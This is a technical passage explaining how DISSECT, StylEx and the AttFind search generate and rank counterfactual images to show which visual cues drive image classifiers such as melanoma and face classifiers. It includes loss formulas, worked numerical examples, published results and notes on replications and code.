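DISSECT builds on progressive exaggeration and so uses a GAN instead of a variational autoencoder. Its generator takes three inputs: a photograph x, a requested probability c, and the index j of one of K concepts. The altered image is

x_{c,j} = G(E(x), c, j)

A concept traversal is a series of images made by keeping the photograph and the concept fixed while raising the requested probability from 0 to 1. Along the series, the learned concept grows stronger and the classifier's output should rise with it. Repeating this for all K concepts gives K traversals of the same photograph. For the melanoma classifier, one traversal might show the mole growing while another shows its border becoming jagged.

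The generator receives the request and the index together as a grid of zeros with a single 1. The row of the 1 gives the requested level, and its column gives the concept. With two concepts and levels that run from 0 to 1 in ten steps, the grid has 11 rows and 2 columns.

Four of the five losses come from progressive exaggeration, extended to several concepts. The classifier loss compares the requested probability with f(x_{c,j}), the one that the classifier gives to the altered image:

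L_f = −[c·ln f(x_{c,j}) + (1 − c)·ln(1 − f(x_{c,j}))]

The generator minimises this log loss. Ghandeharioun and colleagues print the formula without the leading minus sign, but say in a footnote that training minimises the loss. If the request is 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.7, the loss is 0.441. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.325 when the classifier gives the requested 0.9. The difference, about 0.12, is the KL divergence that progressive exaggeration would use here, so the two losses change the generator in the same direction.

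The reconstruction and cycle losses are averaged over the K concepts, so requesting the photograph's original probability should return the photograph whichever concept is selected. The realism loss compares real photographs with images generated for randomly chosen concepts and requested probabilities. Training with the four losses gives EPE-mod, in which different concepts can represent the same cue.

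### A network that guesses which concept changed

The fifth loss comes from an additional network, the disentangler R. It receives two images, before and after a change, and gives a probability for each concept that this concept produced the change. It looks at the photograph with its altered version, and then at the altered version with x̃_{c,j}, the image restored to the original level:

L_r = −ln R_j(x, x_{c,j}) − ln R_j(x_{c,j}, x̃_{c,j})

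R_j is the probability that the disentangler assigns to the correct concept. The training program selects that concept itself, so no human labels are needed.

The generator and the disentangler minimise the same loss, unlike the generator and discriminator of a GAN, which are trained against each other. The disentangler learns to recognise each concept from the change that concept makes, and the generator learns to make changes that are easy to recognise. The complete objective is the weighted sum of the five losses. For the face images, the weights were 1 for the realism and classifier losses, 100 for the two pixel losses and 2 for the disentangler loss.

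In the mole example from the previous section, the generator could add full darkening, a full smear of ink, or half of each. If two concepts both produce the half-and-half image, the disentangler can only guess which concept was used. It gives each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 per pair of images. If one concept darkens the mole and the other adds ink, the disentangler can give the right concept a probability of 0.95 or more, which reduces the loss to about 0.05 or less per pair.

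The loss would also be low if one concept used three quarters darkening and one quarter ink, and the other used the reverse. A network could tell those images apart, but each would still contain both cues. The disentangler penalises concepts that look alike, but it can't detect whether each concept changes only one thing.

### Three tests with planted cues

A planted cue is a spurious feature that researchers add to the training data so that they know in advance which cue an explanation should reveal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on one classifier with a known rule and two with planted cues, and gave EPE-mod the same number of concepts in each test.

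The classifier with a known rule used 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn objects standing on a coloured floor. It had to detect whether the object was red or the floor was cyan, so there were exactly two ways to turn a negative image into a positive one. One of DISSECT's two concept traversals turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. EPE-mod's two traversals made the same change as each other.

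The second test used SynthDerm, a set of about 2,600 artificial skin images of 64 by 64 pixels, drawn by a program written for the test. An image counts as melanoma if the lesion is asymmetrical, has a jagged border, contains several colours or does not fit into a square of 40 by 40 pixels. Surgical markings appear more often on melanomas but do not affect the label. When set to find five concepts, DISSECT found colour, diameter, asymmetry, border, and a mixture of surgical markings and colour. EPE-mod converged on one concept that only vaguely resembled any of the real features.

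DISSECT thus brought out the planted markings without anyone naming them beforehand, but mixed them with other changes. The classifier loss may be the cause, since it trains every concept to move the classifier's output all the way from 0 to 1. If adding markings raises the melanoma score only a little, the generator has to change something else as well to reach a target of 1. Because a program draws these images, one could test this by drawing the same lesions with and without markings and comparing the classifier's outputs.

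For the third test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a selection of CelebA images in which every smiling person had blond hair or bangs (a fringe), and every unsmiling person had dark hair and no bangs. With two concepts, DISSECT produced one traversal that mainly turned the hair blond and another that added bangs without changing the hair colour. EPE-mod again produced the same traversal twice.

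### How to read the distinctness scores

Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured distinctness, the property that different concepts show different cues, by training a new classifier for each method after the method itself had been trained. Like the disentangler, this classifier received an original and an altered image and predicted which concept had been changed. They trained it on three quarters of the image pairs and tested it on the rest. Precision is the share of the classifier's predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of changes for which it predicted the right concept.

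| Dataset (number of concepts) | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes (2) | EPE-mod | 45.3% | 49.6% | 30.3% |
| 3D Shapes (2) | DISSECT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SynthDerm (5) | EPE-mod | 85.1% | 71.1% | 0.7% |
| SynthDerm (5) | DISSECT | 96.0% | 96.5% | 74.6% |
| CelebA (2) | EPE-mod | 18.7% | 50.0% | 15.2% |
| CelebA (2) | DISSECT | 95.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% |

EPE-mod's 85.1% accuracy on SynthDerm means almost nothing, because its recall was 0.7%, so the classifier recognised fewer than one change in a hundred. It probably achieved its accuracy by answering that no concept had changed, which is correct for pairs in which the second image is only a reconstruction. CSVAE, another of the comparison methods, also reached 85.1% on SynthDerm with a recall of zero, so a classifier can evidently get this score without recognising a single concept. DISSECT's lead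 on SynthDerm is therefore much larger than the accuracies suggest, although its recall shows that the classifier still missed about a quarter of its changes.

On the other two datasets, EPE-mod's precision was about 50%, which is chance level for two concepts. This fits the observation that its two traversals looked the same. The accuracy on CelebA is far below 50% because the classifier usually predicted neither concept.

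Ghandeharioun and colleagues also measured how well the classifier's output followed the requests, how realistic the images were, and how much the altered image changed when they added random noise to the photograph. In another test, they trained a new classifier on generated images only and ran it on real ones, to see whether the generated images had kept the relevant information. DISSECT mostly matched or beat EPE-mod on these measures. On CelebA, for example, its FID was 11.1, compared with 13.3 for EPE-mod (lower is better). But on SynthDerm its FID was worse, at 27.5 compared with 24.3, and on both SynthDerm and CelebA its images were more sensitive to noise.

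### Concepts that a network can tell apart

DISSECT's training rewards almost exactly what the distinctness score measures, so its high score is unsurprising. The comparison with EPE-mod is still informative. EPE-mod is DISSECT without the disentangler loss, so the disentangler must have made the concepts different. They may not differ in a useful way, however, and an experiment with the weight of the disentangler loss, λ_r, gives some reason for caution. All the results in this table are for CelebA. A classifier that cannot tell generated images from real ones scores about 50% in the last column.

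| λ_r | Distinctness accuracy | Correlation of requested and obtained output | Accuracy in telling real from generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (EPE-mod) | 18.7% | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.87 | 49.6% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 49.2% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 98.3% |

With a weight of 10, distinctness was as good as before, but the images were obvious fakes and the classifier's output no longer followed the requests. Similarly, a modified variational autoencoder scored 100% for distinctness on 3D Shapes, but its altered images never changed the classifier's decision as intended. A distinctness score is therefore useful only if the images are realistic and the outputs follow the requests. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the weight for each dataset partly by looking at the generated images. The right value varied, and a weight of 10 caused no problems on 3D Shapes.

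Distinct traversals can also show the same cue. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the 3D Shapes test in the opposite direction, starting from images that the classifier had accepted. If the object is red and the floor is not cyan, only changing the object's colour can reverse the decision. One of DISSECT's two traversals turned the object orange, and the other turned it violet. The disentangler distinguishes these changes, but they affect the classifier's decision only because the object is no longer red. A viewer who did not know the rule might conclude that orange and violet each had a special effect. When the object was red and the floor was cyan, each traversal changed both colours at once, again to different shades.

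*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) has a similar problem. It generates counterfactual images for anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual inputs, and it too measures how well concepts are separated by how accurately a classifier can identify them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy ranged from 86% to 99% depending on the detector and task, but the generator used the background to achieve this. On handwritten digits, it produced different versions of the digit itself.

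### Choosing the number of concepts

In the two-concept tests, the researchers knew how many cues to look for, which an auditor would not. If there are too few concepts, some cues have no traversal of their own. This may have happened in the CelebA test, which had only two concepts, because the smile classifier could have used smiling as a third feature. If there are too many, the disentangler rewards the generator for creating artificial differences, such as the orange and violet objects.

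Trying another number of concepts means training the whole system again. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) avoids this by looking for the concepts after training, so finding more of them only requires clustering the latent codes again. It first trains a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image and redraws it by removing noise step by step. It then sorts the latent codes into clusters and uses a linear classifier to find the direction in latent space that leads towards each cluster. Moving a photograph's code in that direction gives its counterfactual.

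Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA by giving blond hair and bangs a single label and trying to recover the two attributes separately. They report a distinctness accuracy of 93%, against 95% for DISSECT, and a slightly better FID, 9.26 against 11.0. Their figures for DISSECT are nearly identical to the originally published ones, so they may have copied them instead of running both methods under the same conditions. More importantly, their method needs only class labels, and the clusters reflect how members of a class differ. A particular classifier may respond to only some of these differences, or to none.

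If DISSECT finds more concepts than a person can review, Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest ranking them by scores such as the correlation between the requested and actual classifier outputs. For the five SynthDerm concepts, this correlation ranged only from 0.90 for diameter to 0.94 for asymmetry, with the mixture of markings and colour at 0.92. The researchers attribute the similar scores to the symmetric design of their experiments. But the classifier loss trains every concept to cover the full range of outputs, so a cue with a weak effect could score as well as a strong one if the generator exaggerated it enough or combined it with other cues.

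Ghandeharioun and colleagues named the concepts by looking at the images and ran no study with human viewers, so the tests do not show whether people would recognise the concepts. They do not claim that every concept will have a meaning or that DISSECT will find all of a classifier's biases. SynthDerm is also far simpler than a real collection of skin photographs, because a short list of settings determines everything in each picture except some random noise.

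## StylEx, which puts the classifier into StyleGAN2 training

DISSECT gives each cue its own input, so the developer has to guess the number of cues before training. StylEx, which Google researchers presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, avoids this guess. It trains a StyleGAN2 generator, whose StyleSpace has thousands of coordinates, and then searches for the coordinates that change the classifier's output. The search can find a cue only if the generator has learned to generate it, so StylEx includes the classifier in training.

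### One training step

For example, a classifier might give a photograph x of a mole a melanoma probability of 0.9. Training keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts only the encoder, generator and discriminator.

The encoder E turns the photograph into a vector w of 512 numbers. It replaces the small network that computes w from random numbers in an ordinary StyleGAN2. The training program then appends the classifier's output for the photograph, C(x), to w, which gives 514 numbers when there are two classes. *[Re] Explaining in Style* (Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022), a replication that rebuilt the network, appended the two logits.

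An affine map for each layer of the generator turns the longer list into that layer's style vector:

s = A·w + B·C(x) + b

Training sets the matrices A and B and the constant vector b. Every style coordinate can therefore depend on the photograph through w, and also directly on the classifier's output. From the style vectors, the generator draws a reconstruction of the photograph:

x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

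The discriminator scores how real x′ looks, and the encoder and classifier run again on x′. If the classifier now gives a melanoma probability of 0.6, the reconstruction has lost something that the classifier uses.

### Losses for realism and resemblance

The total loss in *Explaining in Style* is a sum of four parts:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The adversarial loss, L_adv, keeps the images realistic. In its usual logistic form, the generator minimises

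L_adv = ln(1 + exp(−D(x′)))

while the discriminator minimises ln(1 + exp(−D(x))) + ln(1 + exp(D(x′))). D is the discriminator's score, which is high for images that look real. A reconstruction with a score of −2 costs the generator 2.13, and one with a score of 2 costs it 0.13.

L_reg is StyleGAN2's path regularisation, which keeps the generator smooth:

L_reg = mean of (‖Jᵀy‖₂ − a)²

The matrix J records how much each pixel changes when each coordinate of w changes slightly, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the length ‖Jᵀy‖₂. The loss is low when small steps of the same size in w change the image by about the same amount, whatever the starting point and direction. The loss applies to steps in w, although StylEx later edits images in StyleSpace.

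The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the sum of three terms:

L_x = ‖x′ − x‖₁

L_LPIPS = Σ_l mean over positions of ‖q_l ⊙ (h_l(x′) − h_l(x))‖₂²

L_w = ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

The pixel term L_x keeps shapes and colours in place but penalises blur only lightly, because a blurred texture can have nearly the right colour at every pixel. The perceptual term, LPIPS, penalises the missing texture. It runs a standard recognition network on both images, scales the features h_l from each layer l to the same length, and compares them. The weights q_l come from human judgements of which images look alike.

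The latent term L_w compares the encodings of the photograph and the reconstruction. If part of w did not affect the generator's output, the encoder could not recover that part from the reconstruction, and L_w would be high. An encoder that gave every photograph the same w would bring L_w to zero but make the other two terms large.

The paper gives the sum without weights. Van de Geijn and colleagues list the original model's weights as 1 for the pixel term and 0.1 each for the perceptual and latent terms.

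None of these losses depends on the classifier. If ink covers 2% of a photograph, leaving it out affects the pixel term only in that 2%, so the generator may reduce its loss more by slightly improving the skin than by drawing the ink.

### The loss on the classifier's output

The fourth part penalises the generator when the classifier's output changes:

L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

With 0.9 for the photograph and 0.6 for the reconstruction, this is

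0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.2433 + 0.5545 ≈ 0.31 nats

The divergence is in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The second term dominates because the reconstruction's probability of "benign" is four times the photograph's. As in progressive exaggeration, training backpropagates this loss through the classifier, which stays fixed, to adjust the generator and the encoder.

Google researchers later applied StylEx to medical images in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023). That paper reverses the order of the divergence to KL(C(x) ‖ C(x′)), which gives 0.23 nats for the same example. The order matters more when the reconstruction is badly wrong. Let p be the melanoma probability for the photograph and q the probability for the reconstruction. The gradient with respect to the reconstruction's logit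 has size q(1 − q)·|logit(q) − logit(p)| in the original order and |q − p| in the later one. If the generator turns the mole into an ordinary freckle with q = 0.01, the sizes are 0.07 and 0.89, so the later order corrects the generator much more strongly.

Such a loss occurred when the StylEx team trained a generator on retinal photographs without the classifier. All the retinas it generated were healthy.

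### The classifier as an input and as a loss

Training uses the classifier in two ways: its output is appended to w, and it is used to compute a loss on the generated image. *Explaining in Style* argues that appending the output helps StyleSpace capture more of the attributes that affect the decision, because every style coordinate then depends partly on that output.

Appending the output makes this possible but does not guarantee it. Training could set B to zero, and the appended numbers would then have no effect on the image. Even if B is not zero, an output of 0.9 only groups the photograph with others that score about 0.9. The generator can use this to draw what such photographs have in common, including features that do not affect the classifier's output. The score does not specify whether this particular mole was dark, jagged or covered in ink, so any such detail has to come through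 w.

The KL loss pushes the generator to draw what the classifier uses. Lang and Mosseri (2022) overstate this in *Introducing StylEx* when they write that the loss "guarantees" that the generated image will include subtle details important for the classifier. The loss compares only the classifier's final outputs, so one cue can stand in for another, as in progressive exaggeration. A reconstruction that leaves out the ink but makes the mole a little darker can have a KL loss of zero. The pixel and perceptual terms would still penalise it, but perhaps only slightly.

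The loss is also weak for photographs on which the classifier is very confident. If leaving out the ink lowers the logit from 2 to 0, the loss is 0.43 nats. If it lowers the logit from 6 to 4, the probability barely changes and the loss is only 0.02 nats, about twenty times smaller, even though the ink affects the logit equally in both cases. An accurate classifier may be this confident on many of its images.

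The generator could also match the output with a faint pattern like those in adversarial examples, since it trains on the classifier's gradient. The other losses discourage large changes to the image, but a pattern too weak to see would barely increase them.

It is hard to tell how much the appended classifier output helps beyond the KL loss, because *Explaining in Style* compares the full method only with a version that lacks both.

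*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022), a version of StylEx for chest X-rays, gives the classifier's predicted label to the discriminator as well as the generator. The discriminator can then reject a realistic X-ray of the wrong class. However, as in progressive exaggeration, this also rewards features that merely accompany the class.

Lang and colleagues extended the method to classifiers with several outputs, such as low haemoglobin, sex and age. They appended all the outputs to w and summed a loss for each. With the resulting single generator, they can check each coordinate against every output, for example to see whether a coordinate that raises the score for low haemoglobin also raises the score for "female".

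### Editing the style vector

During training, the appended output is always the one the classifier gave for the photograph. Unlike progressive exaggeration and DISSECT, StylEx never trains the generator to produce an image for a different output.

One could make such a request after training by replacing C(x) with another output c. This would shift the style vectors by B·(c − C(x)) and could move every coordinate, so the mole's colour, its border and the ink might all change together. That would reduce StylEx to a method with a single control for all cues.

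StylEx instead leaves the appended output as it was and edits the style vector computed from it. To change coordinate j, one adds an amount δ to s_j and runs the rest of the generator:

s_j + δ = A_j·w + B_j·C(x) + (b_j + δ)

A_j and B_j are the matrix rows for this coordinate. The right-hand side shows that changing a style value is the same as changing one constant in the affine map. CAMP-eXplain-AI's *Style CheXplain* (2022), the code for the chest X-ray version, adds δ to that constant, generates the image, records the classifier's output and subtracts δ before moving to the next coordinate.

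All other style coordinates keep their values, including whatever part of them came from C(x). If the classifier gave the mole 0.9 and changing one coordinate makes it paler, the other coordinates still reflect an output of 0.9. The generator's input doesn't request a lower score, so if the score falls to 0.5, the change this coordinate made to the picture must have caused it. This makes the result easier to interpret than a series of images generated to match requested scores.

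The disadvantage is that an edited style vector may be unlike any that the generator was trained on. This may happen, for example, when an edit makes a mole pale but leaves all the other coordinates at their values for a photograph with a score of 0.9. The training losses apply only to reconstructions, so the generator was never trained to keep edited images realistic. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large edits can produce unrealistic images.

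### Seven classifiers

*Explaining in Style* tests the method on seven classifiers, which use five collections of images.

| Image collection | What the classifier decides |
|---|---|
| AFHQ (animal faces) | Cat or dog |
| AFHQ | Species of wild cat |
| FFHQ (human faces) | Perceived gender |
| FFHQ | Perceived age |
| PlantVillage (leaves) | Healthy or sick |
| Retinal fundus photographs | Diabetic macular edema (DME) or not |
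| CUB-2011 (birds) | Which of 200 species |

DME is a swelling of the central retina in people with diabetes. All seven classifiers use MobileNet, a compact neural network architecture, and are at least 95% accurate on their test images. FFHQ contains 70,000 photographs, which the team shrank from 1024 to 256 pixels wide. It has no official labels for age or gender, and van de Geijn and colleagues could not find out where the team's labels came from.

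Wild cats, leaves and retinas are harder tests than most earlier work attempted, but the images within each collection are still fairly uniform. In AFHQ, for instance, an animal's face fills the frame. Lang and colleagues, who explained classifiers for eight tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays, say that StyleGAN works well on such standardised images. They warn that it can struggle with clinical photographs of skin, where the background, lighting and camera angle vary. This is a serious limitation for auditing a melanoma classifier on such photographs.

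### Training time and missing code

A trained StylEx model explains only the classifier it was trained with. A hospital that retrains its classifier to remove a bias also has to retrain the generator to see whether the bias is gone.

The StylEx team told van de Geijn and colleagues that training took about a week on eight GPUs. At that rate, training a model for each of the seven classifiers would take 392 GPU-days, or just over a year on a single GPU. The medical models trained for 500,000 steps on images 512 pixels wide, which took eight days on four of Google's TPUv3 chips. Atad and colleagues trained for only about 40,000 steps, on batches of 32 images that were 256 pixels wide. But they also needed a separate model for each of three findings: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

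Google published a notebook that searches for influential coordinates, but not the training code. According to van de Geijn and colleagues, the team could not share that code because of "internal dependencies". Lang and Mosseri say the public repository contains weights for the GANs in the paper, but van de Geijn and colleagues found only one trained model, for perceived age.

The paper also left out details that a replicator needs. Van de Geijn and colleagues learned from correspondence with the StylEx team that it had tried two training procedures. The first used only encoded photographs. The second alternated these with vectors computed from random numbers, as in an ordinary StyleGAN2, and applied only the adversarial loss to the images generated from those vectors. The replicators could not tell which procedure had produced the published results. Only the first worked for them, and even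 then some runs failed.

Another replication, published under the same title, also had to rebuild the training from scratch and used smaller images. Atad and colleagues fed both encoded X-rays and random vectors to their generator in every step, and published their training code and three trained models. Lang and colleagues promised in 2023 to release sample training code. The independent evidence on StylEx comes partly from the one public model and partly from systems that differ from the original in their losses, inputs or image size. If one of these systems does worse than the original, the method may be at fault, or the replicators may have guessed a detail wrongly.

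### Why a coordinate may contain several cues

Lang and Mosseri write that changing one StylEx attribute does not affect the others, but no loss requires this. StylEx has no equivalent of DISSECT's disentangler, which penalises concepts that look alike.

A small example shows why the StylEx losses cannot produce the separation. Suppose one layer of the generator draws a mole by adding two patterns, P for dark colour and Q for ink. The amounts are d and k, so the layer computes

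d·P + k·Q

In the arrangement an auditor would want, one style coordinate equals d and scales P, and another equals k and scales Q. But the affine map could just as well compute the coordinates d + k and d − k, and the layers before could supply the feature maps (P + Q)/2 and (P − Q)/2. The result is

(d + k)·(P + Q)/2 + (d − k)·(P − Q)/2 = d·P + k·Q

If we ignore a normalising step in StyleGAN2, the two generators produce identical images from every w. The discriminator, encoder and classifier therefore give identical results, and all the losses, including the path regularisation, are the same. But in the second generator, raising the first coordinate by 1 adds half a unit of dark colour and half a unit of ink.

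Which of the two arrangements training produces depends on what the architecture makes easy to learn. *Explaining in Style* relies on Wu and colleagues' finding that StyleGAN2 "tends to" develop a disentangled StyleSpace. This may be because the generator applies its nonlinear steps to each feature map separately, which makes some mixtures harder to represent than single patterns. But Wu and colleagues measured the tendency in generators trained without a classifier, and mostly on faces. Even in those generators, some attributes had no coordinate of their own, mostly attributes that occur together with others in the photographs. If clinics mostly mark dark moles with ink, colour and ink are such a pair.

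The KL loss does not help to separate such a pair, because it falls when the generator draws both cues, whether one coordinate controls them or two. The appended classifier output might even encourage mixing, since every coordinate can depend on it and it rises with both cues.

Conversely, one cue can be spread over several coordinates. Before Lang and colleagues showed their medical results to a panel of experts, a specialist in each field removed some attributes, partly because several seemed to show a similar change in different places. If ink were spread this way, each coordinate might add only a small mark and change the classifier's output only slightly. A search that tests one coordinate at a time could then rank all of them low, even though the classifier responds strongly to ink.

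## AttFind, the search that ranks coordinates by their effect on the classifier

A trained StylEx generator has thousands of style coordinates, with no indication of which ones matter to the classifier. AttFind, the search procedure in *Explaining in Style*, finds them by changing each coordinate in each image of a sample, running the classifier on the results, and ranking the coordinates by how much they raise the logit on average.

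### The algorithm line by line

The user sets a target class y, the number M of coordinates to find, and a threshold t. The sample X contains only images that the classifier does not assign to y. To find out what makes a classifier call a mole melanoma, for example, one sets y to melanoma and starts from moles that the classifier labels benign. The search then runs as follows:

1. For every image x in X and every coordinate s not yet on the list, shift s up (d = +1) and down (d = −1), and generate the two altered images.
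2. For each altered image x̃, record the change in the target logit, Δ[x, s, d] = C_y(x̃) − C_y(x).
3. Average Δ[x, s, d] over all images in X, which gives one mean for each coordinate and direction.
4. If both means for a coordinate are positive, set both to zero.
5. Put the coordinate with the largest mean on the list, together with its direction.
6. Remove from X every image whose logit rose by more than t when this coordinate changed.
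7. Start again with the remaining images.

Step 4 discards coordinates that raise the melanoma logit whether they are increased or decreased. Perhaps any distortion of the image raises the logit, in which case it would be wrong to tell a viewer that more of some feature means melanoma. The discard lasts for only one round because the next round computes new means from fewer images.

Step 6 treats an image as explained once a single coordinate has changed its logit enough. Later rounds therefore look for coordinates that change the logits of the remaining images.

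If x in step 2 is the original photograph, Δ also includes any change in the logit caused by reconstruction. Suppose reconstruction alone raises the melanoma logit by 0.5. A coordinate that adds 0.3 in one direction and subtracts 0.3 in the other then appears to change the logit by +0.8 and +0.2, and step 4 discards it. The code that Atad and colleagues published for chest X-rays avoids this by comparing the altered image with the reconstruction.

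The printed algorithm also almost certainly contains a misprint. Its loop runs while the list has fewer than M coordinates *or* images remain, but the paper's text describes a search that stops once it has found M coordinates or no images are left. The "or" in the loop condition should therefore be "and". With "or", the search would continue after finding M coordinates if some images were still unexplained, possibly until it ran out of coordinates. If it explained all the images before finding M coordinates, it would have to average over no images.

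### A worked example with four images

This illustration uses invented numbers. The sample has four images, the threshold is 1.0, and three coordinates change the target logit in their better direction by these amounts:

| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean, all images | Mean, images 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
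| C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Ranking the coordinates once by mean effect gives the order A, B, C. AttFind also picks A first, but then drops images 1 and 2, because A raised their logits by more than 1.0. Over the two remaining images, C has a mean effect of 1.4 and B only 0.1, so AttFind picks C next. C explains images 3 and 4, and the search ends.

Suppose each image's logit must rise by 1.2 for the image to flip to the target class, and the effects of different coordinates add. Changing A and B flips images 1 and 2 but raises the logits of images 3 and 4 by only 0.2. Changing A and C flips all four. The removal step therefore helps when the aim is to flip as many decisions as possible with a few coordinates.

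### The rule and the step size in published code

*Explaining in Style* does not give the size of the shift in step 1. The replication by Van de Geijn and colleagues describes it as a fixed amount. The shift varies from image to image in the code by Atad and colleagues, which adapts Google's search notebook and labels the main functions as coming from *Explaining in Style*. This code finds each coordinate's lowest and highest values in the sample, then shifts the coordinate by 2.5 times the distance from its current value to one of these extremes.

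For example, suppose a coordinate ranges from −1 to 3 in the sample and is 1 in one image. The upward shift is 2.5 × (3 − 1) = 5, which takes the coordinate to 6, and the downward shift takes it to −4. Both values are well outside the sample's range, so the altered images may be unrealistic. If the coordinate is already 3, the upward shift is zero and the image adds nothing to the mean for upward shifts.

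The ranking therefore depends on how far the program pushes each coordinate and how strongly the classifier responds. A single unusual image can change the ranking. If one more image had a value of 5 for this coordinate, the upward shift for the image with a value of 1 would double from 5 to 10. The X-ray notebook sets the multiplier to 5 when it draws altered images for a viewer, so those images show twice the shift that the ranking used.

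The code departs from the printed algorithm in other ways too:

- It stops when the list has the chosen number of entries, whether or not any images remain.
- It has no rule against coordinates that raise the logit in both directions. It treats the two directions as separate candidates, so the same coordinate can appear on the list twice.
- It replaces every negative effect with zero before averaging.
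- It removes an image when the summed effect of all the coordinates chosen so far reaches the threshold, rather than when one coordinate passes it alone.

Replacing negative effects with zero can change which cues appear. Suppose a classifier responds to the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. Darkening the mole might raise the melanoma logit by 1 on light skin and lower it by 1 on dark skin. With equal numbers of light-skin and dark-skin images, the printed algorithm gets a mean of zero and skips the coordinate, while the code gets 0.5. But the code also gives a positive mean to a coordinate with small random effects.

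The threshold matters more. The function's default is 0.2, which a comment in the code describes as a change in probability. The X-ray notebook multiplies this by 500 and applies the resulting threshold of 100 to changes in the logit. It selects 18 coordinates, so the search would remove an image before the last choice only if the first 17 had raised its logit by an average of about 5.9 each. The removal step therefore probably had little or no effect, and without it the search simply ranks coordinates by their mean effect. In the worked example, this setting would give A, B, C.

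The notebook then merges the lists for the two classes and sorts the result again by average effect over the whole sample, so the order a user sees is not the order in which the search chose the coordinates.

A few images whose score moves when almost anything changes could dominate the means. To prevent this, another function in the code sets all of an image's effects to zero if more than 750 of them exceed 0.3. The X-ray notebook leaves this function switched off.

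Van de Geijn and colleagues tested the search on Google's public model for perceived age. They copied its weights into their own version of the network and ran AttFind on 250 latent codes. The top four coordinates changed skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour, as in the original. This confirms that the search gives the same result when someone else runs it on the same generator. A newly trained generator might give different coordinates. The replicators trained one but did not have time to run AttFind on it.

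The replicators also found that the classifier's output for one face didn't match the original paper, which reports a probability of 17%. Both Google's notebook and the replicators' copy gave 39%, so the public model may differ from the one behind the published figures.

### The cost in generator runs

AttFind tests K coordinates in two directions, so each image needs 2K altered versions and one reconstruction. For N images, the generator and the classifier each run N × (2K + 1) times. The StyleGAN2 model in *StyleSpace Analysis* generates images 1024 pixels wide and has 9,088 style coordinates, so each network would run 18,177 times for one image and about 4.5 million times for 250. A computer that generated and classified 100 versions a second would take 12.6 hours to process all 250 images.

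The printed algorithm puts these runs inside the loop, so a literal implementation would repeat most of them in every round. The repeats are unnecessary because every change starts from the same unaltered image and so has the same effect in every round. Atad and colleagues compute the effects once, save them in a table and run the search on the table. The classifier returns the logits of all classes at once, so the same table works for every target class.

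Their program also saves time by testing only the coordinates that control feature maps, not those that convert them into colours. In Wu and colleagues' generator, this would cut the coordinates from 9,088 to 6,048 and the search time by a third. But the omitted coordinates change colour across the whole image, so the search might miss a classifier's response to an overall tint if no feature-map coordinate produced the same tint.

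Van de Geijn and colleagues needed about a minute per image to run AttFind, at a resolution of only 32 by 32 pixels. At that speed, 250 images would take just over four hours. Training the original model took a week on eight GPUs, so an auditor who already has a trained generator can repeat the search with other samples, step sizes and thresholds in comparatively little time.

### Selection by differences between labels

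Wu and colleagues had a different way of choosing coordinates, which needs no altered images. They wanted to find the coordinate that controls a known attribute, such as grey hair, from a few example images that show it. For each example they take the style vector s and compute how far it lies from the average of all generated images:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over all generated images. They then score coordinate u by

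θ_u = |mean of δ_u| / standard deviation of δ_u

with both taken over the examples. The score is high if the examples all differ from the average in the same direction and by a similar amount. Between 10 and 30 examples are typically enough, while an earlier method, InterFaceGAN, required about 10,000 images with the attribute and 10,000 without it.

*Explaining in Style* compares AttFind with this approach by applying the approach to the classifier's labels. The approach then selects the coordinates whose values differ most, after normalisation, between images with one label and images with the other, which measures an association. AttFind instead measures the effect of an intervention, because it changes the coordinate and records what happens to the output. The paper therefore describes AttFind's mean as an estimate of the average causal effect, which is how much an outcome changes on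 average when someone sets a variable to a new value.

The two approaches can disagree, as in the earlier example where clinics mostly ink dark moles and the classifier responds only to the ink. Among the images the classifier labels melanoma, the coordinate for darkness might have a mean δ of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a score of 3. The coordinate for ink might have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives 1.5. The rule of Wu and colleagues would rank darkness first. Unless one coordinate controlled both, AttFind would find that darkening a mole doesn't change the logit and that adding ink raises it.

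The rule of Wu and colleagues works well enough for editing images, because someone who wants to turn hair grey can see in the edited photograph whether it worked. A coordinate's influence on a classifier is not visible in the picture, so measuring it requires running the classifier. In the tests reported in *Explaining in Style*, changing coordinates selected by label differences flipped far fewer decisions than changing those selected by AttFind, although the two sets came from differently trained generators.

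### Explaining a single image

A list of coordinates with large average effects may explain a particular decision poorly. In the worked example, C has the lowest mean effect over the four images, yet it is the only coordinate with much effect on the classifier's output for images 3 and 4.

*Explaining in Style* offers two strategies for choosing coordinates for a single image. Independent selection changes one coordinate at a time and returns the k coordinates with the largest effects on that image's classification. For image 3, it would rank C first, since A and B have much smaller effects.

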